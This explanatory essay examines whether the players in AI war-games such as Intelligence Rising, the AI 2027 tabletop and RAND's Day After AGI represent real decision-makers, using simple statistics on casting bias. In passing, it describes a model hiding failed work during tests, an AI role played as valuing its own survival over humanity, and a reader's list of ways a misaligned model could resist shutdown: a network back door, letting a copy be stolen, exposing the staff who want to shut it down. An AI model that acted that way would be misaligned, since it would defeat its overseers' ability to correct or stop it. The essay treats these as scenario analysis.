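# Who should play in AI war-games: how well players represent real decision-makers, and whether recruiting experts helps

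## What an AI war-game is and what it means for its players to be representative

A war-game is an exercise in which people take the roles of decision-makers and choose what to do as a scenario unfolds. The Prussian army developed the method in the late eighteenth century to teach strategy, and businesses, medical schools and emergency agencies later adopted it. An AI war-game applies it to a future in which artificial intelligence advances quickly. A small group plays presidents, heads of AI companies, safety researchers and sometimes the AI systems themselves, covering months or years of that future in an afternoon. The lessons organisers draw from the game depend in part on who played.

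*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) adopts the game designer Peter Perla's definition of a war-game, in which the players' decisions alter the course of events and events in turn alter the decisions. NATO's handbook similarly requires that players make decisions, face some friction from the game's mechanics, and learn the results. Rubel would not call an event a war-game if it yields only a record of what the participants said. Insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, a "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". People who work on AI policy are less strict and usually count discussion-based "tabletop exercises" as war-games too.

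### How a game runs

Each player occupies a seat, which is a role such as the US president or the head of an AI company. The people in the seats in one game are its cast. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a version with eight seats: a president and a defence chief each for China and the United States, and a chief executive and a head of the AI lab each for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. That project became Intelligence Rising, one of the two best-known AI war-games. A session usually has four to twelve players and takes about four hours, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin worked on the game. The other well-known game comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*,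 Steven Adler recalls about a dozen people at a conference table, one of whom played the whole AI safety community.

An AI war-game proceeds in rounds, each representing a period of time. In the game Adler joined, thirty minutes represented a few months. Avin and colleagues' early free-form games had four to eight rounds of one or two years each. In each round, the players negotiated, chose private actions, chose public ones, and then heard from the facilitator how the world had changed. They could take any action they could think of in the time available. Players taxed technology companies or broke them up, poached researchers, spied, lobbied, sabotaged rivals' systems and signed agreements.

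The facilitator decides what the players' actions lead to. Rubel separates games in which fixed rules and tables produce the results from games in which umpires rule on them. AI war-games mostly use umpires, though some use dice for particular questions, such as whether a research project succeeds. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results in their free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's own understanding of the world. Rubel thinks umpired games are good for discovering relationships and finding flaws in plans, but no use for finding out who would win.

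The game ends with a discussion. The facilitator reveals whatever was hidden, and the players judge how well each role met its own goals. Players can also object to actions or rulings they found implausible.

An invented example shows where a player's own views enter the game. In the third round, the player acting as the head of an AI company learns that a new model is ready and can do the work of a good research engineer. The company's alignment team, which tries to make its models pursue intended goals, reports that the model sometimes hides failed work during tests. The team wants three more months. A rival is perhaps six weeks behind, and the White House has requested a briefing.

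Suppose the player has worried about AI risk for years. This player gives most weight to the alignment team's report, holds the model back and offers the rival a joint pause. A technology investor in the same seat gives most weight to the rival's six weeks, releases the model with some extra monitoring and briefs the White House afterwards. Both players have followed the rules, but the role sheet left open, for example, how much the company head cares about market share, whether the board would accept a delay, and whether the alignment team has raised false alarms before. Each player filled these gaps from personal belief, probably without noticing. The facilitator's own beliefs then affect the rulings on whether the rival accepts the pause and whether the model's concealment does any harm. Round four starts from the results, so the player in the president's seat faces a situation that a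 different company head would not have created.

Playing a role changes how people think. Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which Cyert, March and Starbuck gave subjects the same data and got significantly different forecasts depending on the role each subject played. So a player does not simply choose the policy they personally prefer. But the experiment does not show that a role makes people think like the real decision-maker. A player assigned to be a company head could just as easily act like a stereotype of one.

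### What a game is for

How much it matters that players are representative depends on the purpose of the game. NATO splits war-games into learning games and analytical ones. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) distinguishes teaching, exploration and analysis. When deciding who should play, it helps to separate four purposes: teaching the players, exploring possibilities, rehearsing a response, and forecasting what actors will do.

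Teaching makes the lightest demands on the cast. The thing the organiser hopes to change is the player, so the players should be people who need the lesson, whether or not they resemble anyone in power. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, argue that games teach because players must act on the story and live with the results, which brings the experience closer to real life than reading a novel would. Their main example is the US Navy's series of games in the 1920s and 1930s, which helped to train the commanders who later won the war in the Pacific. A student who plays a president badly may still learn something about being president. (The student may also learn something false, if everyone else at the table behaves as no government would.)

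In a war-game meant to explore what could happen, the players' moves must be possible, and it helps if some are unlikely. Avin and colleagues suggested that about one action in ten should be one that the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. If players always made the most typical choice, the game would miss these less likely possibilities.

Players need to meet a higher standard when the game is a rehearsal. The policy research organisation RAND runs two-hour exercises called Day After AGI. AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence", roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on runs in which participants played the senior US officials who advise the president in a crisis. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One game week later, they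 learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. The researchers wanted to know which facts, capabilities and prepared plans the participants would look for. Players can answer that usefully if they know what such officials do and what they have available, even if the real officials would choose differently.

Forecasting depends more on who plays than any other use of a war-game does, because the players' choices are themselves the result. Many practitioners reject this use. Rubel holds that a war-game can never truly predict, and can at best indicate possibilities and some links between cause and effect. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, likewise say that games explain why and how an outcome came about and do not predict it. Yet summaries of games can still turn into forecasts. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race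 dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) looks for recurring patterns in 43 games of Intelligence Rising, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the game's developers as warning that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms". Taken literally, the warning describes people playing the role of tech firms, and it applies to real firms only if those people choose roughly as the heads of tech firms would. Goldblum and Reddie complain that people often confuse exploratory games with analytical ones, which happens when readers take what players did as evidence of what real firms would do.

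Elizabeth Bartels, in her work on game design at RAND, divides policy games differently, by the kind of knowledge the organiser wants. System exploration games gather experts' views of how a problem works. Alternative conditions games put players in differing circumstances and compare their decisions. Innovation games produce new options, and evaluation games test an existing plan. Eccentric players are useful in an innovation game but a serious problem in an evaluation game, because a plan may succeed only because the players acting as opponents responded in ways real opponents would not.

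Games that compare alternative conditions are partly protected from the bias that unrepresentative players introduce. Goldblum and Reddie would randomly assign players to groups, some of which would play a crisis with hypersonic weapons and others the same crisis without them. If the players are too cautious by the same amount in both versions, their excess caution doesn't affect the measured difference. But if hypersonic weapons frighten students more than they frighten generals, using students as players would still bias the comparison.

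### Four parts of representativeness

Each seat in a war-game stands for a real person or body, called the represented decision-maker. A player is representative to the extent that he or she, in that seat and scenario, would choose as the represented decision-maker would. The same person can therefore be representative in one seat and not in another. A former deputy secretary of defence, for example, might make a convincing secretary of defence but a poor head of an AI company. Players don't have to mirror a population, as a pollster's sample does, so likeness of age or nationality matters only so far as it affects choices. Since a real leader might go either way on a close call, the comparison is between tendencies. If the real company head would release a model seven times in ten, a pool of players who release it seven times in ten represents that head well, though any single game may go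 the other way.

It is not always obvious whom a player represents. "The US president" could mean the current president or any plausible holder of the office. Smith and colleagues chose the looser reading, in which participants represented the interests and responsibilities of a position and did not have to imitate anyone who had held it. That reading is sensible for a rehearsal but too loose for a forecast of what a particular administration will do. The definition barely applies to the player representing the AI, because that decision-maker does not exist yet. Adler, who played the AI, rolled dice to determine its values and got an AI that would preserve itself at humanity's expense if it had to choose. He remarks that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

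A player can differ from the decision-maker they represent in four ways: their goals, their knowledge, the institutional limits on what they can do, and what they stand to lose.

The first thing to consider is the goals of the person being played, because players have to guess them. Organisers tell players to pursue the aims of the role, but a role sheet can hardly specify how a company head would weigh a month's lead against a small chance of catastrophe. A player who finds that choice easy may be relying on their own values instead of the company head's.

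Players' knowledge can be technical or institutional. Technical knowledge is knowledge of AI, such as what a test result means, how fast models might improve, and how hard it would be to copy one. Institutional knowledge is knowledge of how a particular body makes decisions, such as who takes part, who can veto, and which memos get read. People often have one without the other. An alignment researcher may see at once why a model's concealment in tests is alarming but have no idea whether a chief executive could delay a release without losing the board's support. A retired official may understand how an institution makes decisions but not why the concealment matters. Avin and colleagues found that many of their players had at least some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but that the same was not true for technology chief executives or heads of AI labs. They think players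 should ideally have a background in both AI and the settings in which people make decisions about it.

Players can also be unrepresentative because they know too much. Someone playing the president shouldn't understand AI training better than any likely president would, unless the real president would have advisers with that understanding and would listen to them.

The limits on a real decision-maker include law, advisers, money and rivals. A player who knows all about these limits may still not feel them, because nobody in the game, such as a general counsel, enforces them. Rubel describes an example from the Global War Game, which the US Naval War College played every year from 1979 to 2001. In the 2000 game, a small cell of subject-matter experts stood in for the whole national command. Under pressure from the game's directors, the cell made quick, streamlined and aggressive decisions,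 which let the players below it strike first and win an overwhelming victory. The organisers concluded that fast, networked command was very beneficial. Rubel judges that conclusion invalid, because no real national leadership would have worked like that cell. The experts knew enough for the job but lacked the procedures and institutions that slow a government down.

Last, nobody dies in a war-game, and according to Rubel players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. He thinks they are also more aggressive because no subordinate commander protests when a player puts his unit in needless danger, and because they need not prepare for anything after the final move. Perla and McGrady agree that a game cannot reproduce the stresses of reality, but they think an absorbing one comes close enough to be useful. They cite Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise of June 2001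 in which the former senator Sam Nunn played the president and afterwards told Congress of "simulated shock, stress, and horror". Both articles rest more on long experience of running games than on measurement, and they are compatible, since a player can be upset and still take risks that a president would not. Dark Winter also illustrates that representative players cannot make up for a bad scenario. Its casting was unusually good, because several players had held jobs in which they would have handled a real outbreak, but the designers assumed that each smallpox case would infect ten more people, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many.

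### Two worries and a proposed remedy

One worry critics have about AI war-games is that the players are few and come from a narrow pool, the people an organiser can persuade to spend an afternoon playing. Many are forecasters, researchers and others who already think a lot about advanced AI, and they may not make the choices a president or chief executive would. Some organisers acknowledge this problem. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the *AI 2027* exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement in September 2025 and assigned roles by expertise. It warned that the game was only as good as the participants' ability to model their characters' perspectives.

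The other worry is that players know too little. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (2019) argues that the newer a concept is, the less players know about it and the fewer experts there are to invite. Worse, players who are not experts may believe that they are. Rubel concludes that if the key players in a game meant to test a concept do not understand the material, nobody can accept the results.

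Choosing players to address one of the two complaints can make the other worse. AI forecasters may know the technology well but choose quite differently from a president. Replacing them with former officials who have a president's habits may mean that the players misread the technology.

The usual proposal is to recruit insiders, people who work or recently worked in the institution they would represent. Staff of AI companies would play the companies, members of alignment teams would play the alignment teams, and officials would play the government. These players should bring institutional knowledge, and those from the companies should also bring technical knowledge. The proposal assumes that this knowledge brings their choices closer to those the real decision-maker would make. It also assumes that working in an institution teaches a person how its head makes decisions, which is less obvious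 for an engineer three levels down than for a chief of staff.

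## How the choice of players distorts a game's result

An organiser who has doubts about a game's players can either run more games or look for better players. These remedies reduce different errors, and a short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much each can help.

In the earlier example, a company head's alignment team wants three more months before a release. The chance that the real company head would wait is q, and the chance that a player picked at random from the organiser's pool would wait is p. The organiser runs n independent games, each with new players, and estimates q as the share of games in which the company head waits.

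The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. Casting bias is the gap between p and q, which exists because people from the pool do not choose as the company head would. Sampling error is the luck that comes from having played only a few games. Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value. Here it equals:

(p − q)² + p(1 − p)/n

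The first term, the casting bias squared, does not depend on the number of games. The second is the variance of a share counted over n independent games, so doubling n halves it. The square root of the total is a typical error on the same scale as the probabilities.

Suppose the real company head would wait 30% of the time (q = 0.30), but the pool is full of people who worry about AI risk and would wait 60% of the time (p = 0.60). With 10 games the mean squared error is 0.09 + 0.024, so the typical error is about 0.34, or 34 percentage points. Forty games reduce it only to 0.31, and no number of games can bring it below 0.30. If the organiser instead finds players closer to the real head, who would wait 40% of the time, the typical error is about 0.24 with only five games.

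| Number of games | Typical error if p = 0.60 | Typical error if p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Better players are still not always worth recruiting if it means running fewer games. If they were so hard to recruit that the organiser could run only two games, the typical error would be 0.36, slightly worse than with ten games using the original pool. A third game would reduce the error to 0.30, a level the original pool could only approach as the number of games grew without limit.

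Extra games can also make an organiser more confident of a wrong answer. If the company head waits in 6 games out of 10, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 90%, which just includes the true value. With 24 out of 40, the interval runs from about 45% to 75% and excludes it. The 40 games give a fairly good estimate of how the pool of players behaves, which an organiser can easily mistake for an estimate of how real company heads behave.

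Researchers can estimate the sampling error from the game records, but not the casting bias, because nobody knows q. Playing the same game with a second pool of players would help a little. But it would take roughly a hundred games with each pool to distinguish one that makes a given choice 60% of the time from one that makes it 40% of the time, and researchers still wouldn't know which pool was closer to the real company head.

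### Events that never happened in any game

An organiser may dismiss a possible course of events by saying that it never came up in play. How much that is worth depends first on the number of games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games of Intelligence Rising, so take 43 as the example and suppose that some event happened in none of them. If the event has a chance p of happening in each game, and the games are independent, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 43 times. That falls to 5% when p is about 0.067. The 95% upper limit is therefore near 7%: if the event were more common than that among these players, 43 games would probably have produced it at least once. (A handy approximation is three divided by the number of games.)

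The limit applies to games with players from that pool and does not directly constrain q. Players from the pool might take an action 1% of the time when a real government would take it 20% of the time. The action would then be absent from about 65% of 43-game series.

Such a gap may arise because the players didn't think of the action, they ran out of time in a half-hour round, or the facilitator ruled it out. The problem is worst for the AI's role, since no human player can plan like a superintelligence. An event that does occur is better evidence, at least for exploration, because someone in the role thought of it and the facilitator found it plausible.

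### When 43 games count as 18

The calculations so far treat every game as independent, but games with the same facilitator are not, because the facilitator's views affect all the rulings. A facilitator who thinks agreements between rivals collapse easily will tend to make them collapse in game after game.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, which they use when they interview several people from the same village. If each facilitator runs m games, and r is the correlation between games with the same facilitator, the effective number of games is:

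n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

A correlation of 0 means that two games with the same facilitator are no more alike than any other two, and a correlation of 1 means that they always turn out the same. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name three lead facilitators for the 43 games. If they split the games equally, each ran about 14 (m ≈ 14). Nobody has measured the correlation, but even a value of 0.1 would make the 43 games only as informative as about 18 independent ones. The upper limit on the probability of an event that never happened in the games would then rise from about 7% to about 15%.

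Running more games with the same three facilitators would help less and less. At that correlation, the effective number of games can never exceed 30, even if they ran thousands. Dividing the original 43 games among six facilitators would raise the effective number from 18 to about 27. The correction deals only with differences between facilitators. If all of them share a belief about how AI will develop, that belief biases every game in the same direction, and running more games would not reduce that bias.

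Inviting the same players repeatedly also distorts results. Rubel describes a large military organisation that combined the findings of many war-games by giving more weight to those that came up most often. Its system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts, and organisers tended to invite the same ones each time. An expert with a particular outlook would make much the same comment at every game, and the system would count each repetition as further support.

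Rubel recommends collecting what each game reveals about a problem and ignoring how often events occur across games. He imagines two naval games in which several ships of the same type sink. In one, the umpires assessed the ships' defences with care. In the other, they sank ships on purpose to see how the staff would handle the reports, so the combined losses are not good evidence that the type is vulnerable. His advice is good for a mixture of unrelated games. Counting makes more sense when organisers repeat one game under nearly the same rules, provided they remember that the count describes their own players and facilitators.

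### Errors over a sequence of decisions

In an AI war-game, each decision sets up the next. Suppose a story depends on six of them: a company head releases a model, a rival follows, the president orders an inspection, and so on. If the player at each step has an 80% chance of choosing what the real decision-maker would have chosen in that situation, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all six choices match the real decision-makers' choices is 0.8^6, or 26%. With players who are right 90% of the time, it is 53%.

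Goldblum and Reddie write that a game played once shows at best "a" potential future, and not the most likely one. One reason is that even if every player is fairly good, one of them may choose wrongly at some point, and everyone else then faces a situation that the real decision-makers might never have met. Later players may respond to it perfectly and still move the game further from anything likely to happen.

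Errors matter less when the organiser cares about the broad outcome and not the exact path, because some decisions don't change how the game ends. If the government would have imposed a pause anyway, it hardly matters whether the company head offered one first. A later decision can also correct an earlier one, as when a cautious president restrains a company whose player was too bold.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose two company heads would each wait half the time, independently of each other, so that both wait 25% of the time. If one player waits 30% of the time and the other 70%, both wait in 21% of games, which is close to the true rate. But if both players come from a cautious pool and each waits 70% of the time, both wait in 49% of games, almost twice the true rate. Players from a single narrow pool are likely to err in the same direction. In a race, one player's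 error may also increase another's, because a player who sees a rival rush ahead has more reason to hurry.

### Control against realism

Some researchers have tried to make war-games more like laboratory experiments by changing one feature at a time. Goldblum and Reddie, for example, compared crises with and without hypersonic weapons. Critics think this makes the games, and often the players, too unlike their real counterparts. The dispute is partly about internal and external validity. A game has internal validity if the researcher can be confident that the changed feature caused the difference in play, and external validity if the finding also holds for people outside the game, such as presidents.

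SIGNAL, a game about nuclear conflict, is tightly controlled. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a first round of data collection with 479 usable games, 447 of them online. In each game, three players ran fictional countries, two of which had nuclear weapons. In some versions, the nuclear powers also had more specialised weapons, such as precise low-yield ones, so that the researchers could test whether these made nuclear use more likely. Fixed rules determined the results, so an umpire's opinions could not affect them. The designers avoided giving the countries familiar shapes or colours because, in early tests, a slight resemblance to a real country had changed how people played.

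The players included military and national security staff, students, members of the public and workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a website where people do small tasks for pay). This broad pool made hundreds of games possible. According to Goldblum and Reddie, who worked on the project, the results gave some support to the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely.

These gains came with a loss of realism. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that SIGNAL lacks the contact with professional policymakers that a seminar-style game can offer. They built in no taboo against nuclear weapons, leaving the players to develop one, and made a nuclear strike cost about as much as other attacks. How often players used the weapons is therefore poor evidence of how often leaders would, though differences in use between versions of the game may still be informative. Some players also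 ignored the game's goals. They tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible, provoked the others for fun, or fired nuclear weapons at random. The researchers asked all players about their national security expertise but left the analysis of its effect on play to later work.

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations research* that the advantage of war-games over other methods is that behaviour in them is closer to behaviour in the real world. This is partly because elite players resemble actual decision-makers more than typical survey respondents do. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, a review of their article, objects that war-games might be more realistic than surveys but still not realistic enough, since the lives at stake are imaginary.

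The two approaches can be combined. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) describe the International Crisis Wargame in *Wargaming as a Methodology*. The game tests how cyberattacks on nuclear command systems affect decisions about nuclear weapons. They recruited mainly people with senior experience in government, business or the military, or with nuclear or cyber expertise, so that each group would resemble a head of state's inner circle. They then randomly assigned groups of four to six players to one of four versions of the game. The players' own systems might be vulnerable, the players might have a way into the enemy's systems, both might be true, or neither. Facilitators could not add to their fixed script. The game has run more than a hundred times with over five hundred players, and the pool has widened enough to allow some comparison between experts and others.

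Schechter and colleagues think that internal validity has to come first, and they use dice to explain why. If a hundred people throw a six-sided die, about half the throws will be even, and a different hundred people should get much the same result. But if the researcher hands out a seven-sided die by mistake, the answer will be wrong no matter who throws it. This is a fair warning that good players cannot make up for a badly designed game. It is a weaker argument about who should play, because a die's odds hardly depend on who throws it, while a choice about nuclear weapons may depend a great deal on who makes it. The article allows that a result might not carry over if the new players throw differently in a way that matters. Reddie still listed whether elite players choose differently as an open question in slides presented at ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict.

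Cheap games with a broad pool of players reduce sampling error, and expert players are meant to reduce casting bias. Random assignment makes the versions of a game comparable, but it does not make the players resemble the decision-makers they portray. A random sample of the public would not solve this problem for AI war-games, because it would represent only the public. There are too few heads of leading AI companies to draw a useful random sample of them, and few people know them well. An organiser who insists on players from either group will run few games and probably have the same people play repeatedly.

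### Useful without being a forecast

Many war-gamers would reply that these calculations are irrelevant to their work, because they do not use games to estimate probabilities. Curry (2020) makes this case in *Professional Wargaming*, while admitting how bad the games can be. He compared how four sets of Cold War rules treated a Soviet T-62 tank firing at a stationary British Chieftain 750 metres away. The chance of hitting and destroying the Chieftain ranged from 6% to 96%. Some of the rules covered about half a minute of firing and one covered a single shot, but this explains little of the spread, since the single shot had the highest chance. Curry still considers professional games valuable because they train people, let them practise making decisions under pressure, and help them see a conflict from the other side.

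He also describes games that improved real decisions. During the Second World War, Captain Gilbert Roberts of the Royal Navy and his staff re-enacted German submarine attacks on Allied convoys, worked out better tactics for the escort ships, and taught them to the ships' commanders. They then used the results at sea to guide their next games. The games' success depended on frequent checks against real battles, which organisers of AI war-games cannot count on.

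A different defence is that a game is a thought experiment. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better”?* (2024) argues that a game's insights are valid if the players' decisions faithfully reflect their understanding of the situation, whether or not the decisions succeed. By that standard, a player cannot misrepresent a president, because the game is evidence only about the player. The position is consistent, but it means the game cannot support claims about what presidents would do.

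Tecott doubts that researchers can give up prediction so easily. She quotes Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' advice to "strive for realism, not prediction", and asks what realism is for if not to learn how similar factors would affect people outside the game. A researcher who knows why players escalate should be somewhat better at judging when real leaders will. Tecott means probabilistic predictions from well-designed games repeated many times, and she accepts that nobody should predict a war from a single game.

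Whether casting bias matters depends on the lesson. Rubel mentions an exercise in which a state emergency agency learned that federal help would not arrive after a disaster unless the state formally requested it. That was true whoever played the governor. But a finding that AI companies race each other may depend on the players, since others might have chosen not to race.

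## Who has played AI war-games and what the organisers saw

The finding that AI companies race each other comes largely from Intelligence Rising, so it matters who played the companies in that game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count the experts in their 43 games by game, not by role, but they describe the groups in enough detail to show what kind of people the players were drawn from.

### Intelligence Rising

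The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalled almost 200 hours of play. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI risk. Each of those games had 20 to 60 players, who were strangers to one another. In the other 38 games, an existing group arranged to play together, usually with 8 to 12 players in teams of two or three.

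| Group that arranged the game | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tank or NGO | 7 |
| University course | 7 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 |
| Student group | 6 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Courses and student groups account for half of these 38 games. That suits the game's main purpose, since CSER presents it as training for "present and future decision-makers". AI companies arranged four games, although most of their employees have never led an AI company. The list has no separate row for governments, even though two of the four teams typically play states.

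In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or AI governance. In 15 more, over half were training for such work, and in another 14, at least a couple of players were working in or training for these fields. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that this expertise made the players' actions and the resulting stories more realistic.

They are probably right about the technical side. The same figures are weaker evidence that players share real decision-makers' goals, because people who train for a career in AI governance have usually already decided that AI is important and could go badly wrong, and few presidents have that background.

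Groups heard of the game by word of mouth, which kept the players within social circles interested in AI strategy and risk. It also limited the games' geographic spread. Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. The other eight were entirely online. None of the games with a known location was in China, although four of the eight roles in the version Avin and colleagues described in 2020 were Chinese leaders.

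The facilitators noticed that some players were uneasy in Chinese roles and that players had trouble switching between US presidents of different parties. A game that covers eight years includes two presidential elections, and a player who keeps the old president's policies makes the American government look steadier than it is. Players' backgrounds also affected how they played.

The facilitators also found no clear link between a player's confidence in a role and their accuracy. This is a problem for the discussion at the end of a game, when players judge whether each other's moves were plausible, because they can easily mistake a confident performance for an accurate one. It is also unclear who at the table could tell the difference. The three facilitators have doctorates in the history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems, which prepare them reasonably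 well to rule on AI progress but not to judge a portrayal of the Chinese president.

The rules partly shape how players portray decision-makers. Since 2020 each team has had formal conditions for victory, and there are also conditions under which everybody loses. A player who knows what counts as winning has to guess less about what a company head wants. But the designers had to make that guess when they wrote the conditions, and if they guessed wrong, every group of players will be wrong in the same way.

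The designers also influenced one of the patterns they later observed. They built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments regulated early or invested in foresight. In most games the companies did outpace the governments, whose policies were mostly reactions to trouble that had already begun. The companies' speed was partly a result of the game's design, but the governments' failure to do much about it came from the players. That failure is more interesting, because these players knew more about AI than the general population. It is only weak evidence that real governments would do even worse, though, because a real government has thousands of staff, while a team in the early tabletop version could take only two policy actions per turn.

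The setting also affected play. People in online games were more often distracted by email, and teams in the same room tended to come up with more creative actions. The facilitators do not think this changed the storylines. But when a move is missing from an online game, the video-call format could be as much the reason as the players' views of what a government would do.

Most of these observations are recollections. After each game, the facilitators were supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. For the 2025 article, Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator their own forms as a reminder. Each facilitator then wrote a separate list of lessons, and the three sorted the lists into groups together.

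The three facilitators sensibly wrote their lists separately, but by then they had exchanged lessons for years and often worked together. They ran 20, 19 and 15 of the games, which adds up to 54, so between 6 and 11 games had more than one of them in charge. The earlier calculation, which gave each facilitator 14 separate games, therefore somewhat overstated how independent the games were. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same people designed the game, ran it and wrote the article, and that they found new facilitators through their own professional networks.

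### The AI Futures Project's games

The AI Futures Project's standard game starts later, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. In *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, Parzival, who organised an open game in Munich, quotes the project's own summary of how its games turn out. Most end with the development of superintelligence. Sometimes governments let power pass to the leading company, and sometimes the AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a third world war.

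Words like "sometimes" and "a few" do not allow the calculations that 43 counted games do. The opening of the story may partly explain even what "always" happened, because players who have just learned that China stole an AI are likely to be thinking about espionage and hacking.

The project's own games are selective about players. In the one Adler joined, the organisers expected players to draw on experience in fields such as AI and national security. Two people played the White House, as president and chief of staff, but only one played the AI safety community. That community consists of many organisations that disagree about, for instance, whether to work with AI companies. A single player can resolve such disagreements alone and act at once, much as the small cell did in Rubel's naval example. Even a very representative safety researcher could not correct this, because the problem would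 come from having one player stand for the whole community.

Adler is an AI researcher, and that expertise might have been more useful for playing a company than for playing the AI, a role with no real decision-maker to represent. But someone who knows how developers test their models is a good choice for exploring how a model might evade those tests.

Two variants of the game show how much the outcome may depend on how one role is played. In "Plan A", the organisers made the US government more competent and more alarmed about AI than they expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", China was given the competence and alarm instead, while everyone else played their roles roughly as they expected the real actors to behave, and the AIs won easily.

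A player who took part in both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad, and in the first game even Brazil would not back a Chinese counterproposal for fear of offending Washington. China had little to offer an American government and company that were winning the race and did not care about the danger. One organiser agreed that China's position was hard but thought its player could have been bolder, and wanted to try again. Each variant was played only once, so nobody can tell how much the outcome depended on China's weak position and how much on its player's caution. Several more games of "Optimal China" with different people playing China would help.

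It would also help to know who that person was. But the players met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who was there. The rule lets officials and company staff speak more freely. It also means that an outside reader can learn that China's player was cautious, but not whether that player was a China scholar or a software engineer.

People playing the AI may also overlook strategies available to it. In one of the two endings of the *AI 2027* scenario, the company discovers that its most advanced model is misaligned and restrains it. A reader objected that such a model would surely have taken precautions, such as hiding a back door in the company's network, letting a competitor steal a copy of the model, or exposing wrongdoing by the employees who wanted to shut it down. One of the scenario's writers replied that none of this had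 happened in their war-games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, but also suspected that some of these schemes were riskier than the reader supposed. Devising them did not require a superintelligence, since a reader had thought of them.

Other people also run the game, with very different players. In Munich, anyone could sign up if they first spent at least ten minutes on the *AI 2027* website. Players chose their own roles from a list that included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Xi Jinping and *The New York Times*, and each month of the story took ten minutes to play. The announcement of a game in Montréal, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, moves the start to January 2028 and gives the leading company two seats, one for its leadership and one for its safety team. These games may teach the players a lot, but results from "the AI 2027 game" could come from national security specialists or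 from whoever was free that night. Few people in either group could accurately represent someone like Xi Jinping.

### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND has gone furthest in bringing in people with government experience. In its Day After AGI exercises, players act as the president's advisers, meeting as the cabinet-level Principals Committee of the National Security Council. RAND's Rich Girven described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Around October 2025 he counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play across all players. At two hours a run, that comes to about 13 players per run.

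Players have less to guess in this format than in other AI war-games. They don't have to invent policies from scratch, because they receive options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and an expert briefs them on the crisis. The facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting, which is an influential job in a real crisis.

Smith and colleagues describe in unusual detail who attended the four runs in which AI agents carry out a cyberattack. "Principals" here are people who have held the most senior posts, such as deputy secretary of a department.

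| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government, while the third had one current or former government staffer among eleven analysts, nine of them junior. Across all four runs, people with government experience filled 17 of the 50 places. In two of the groups, current or former principals played roles they knew at first hand, which is the clearest case in any of these games of people playing something like their own job.

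Even these officials were not a random selection. The researchers began with people whose current or most recent office dealt closely with AI policy. They then invited people from agencies whose security responsibilities AI might affect, followed by policymakers who had shown an interest in AI or whom earlier invitees recommended. They deliberately mixed technical experts with officials who had no technical training but cared about the subject. A real Principals Committee would consist of whoever held the posts at the time, some of whom might never have thought about an AI escaping control.

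The players varied enough across the four runs to allow a rough comparison between officials and analysts, but Smith and colleagues instead pooled the notes to find needs that came up repeatedly. Players in all four runs wanted to know who was behind the attack and doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines. In two runs they discussed how the public would react. It would be interesting to know whether those two had the most officials or the fewest. The comparison would have been imperfect anyway, because the researchers made small changes to the scenario as they went along. Its absence hardly matters for their purpose, since a missing emergency plan is a real gap whether a former deputy secretary or a junior analyst notices it.

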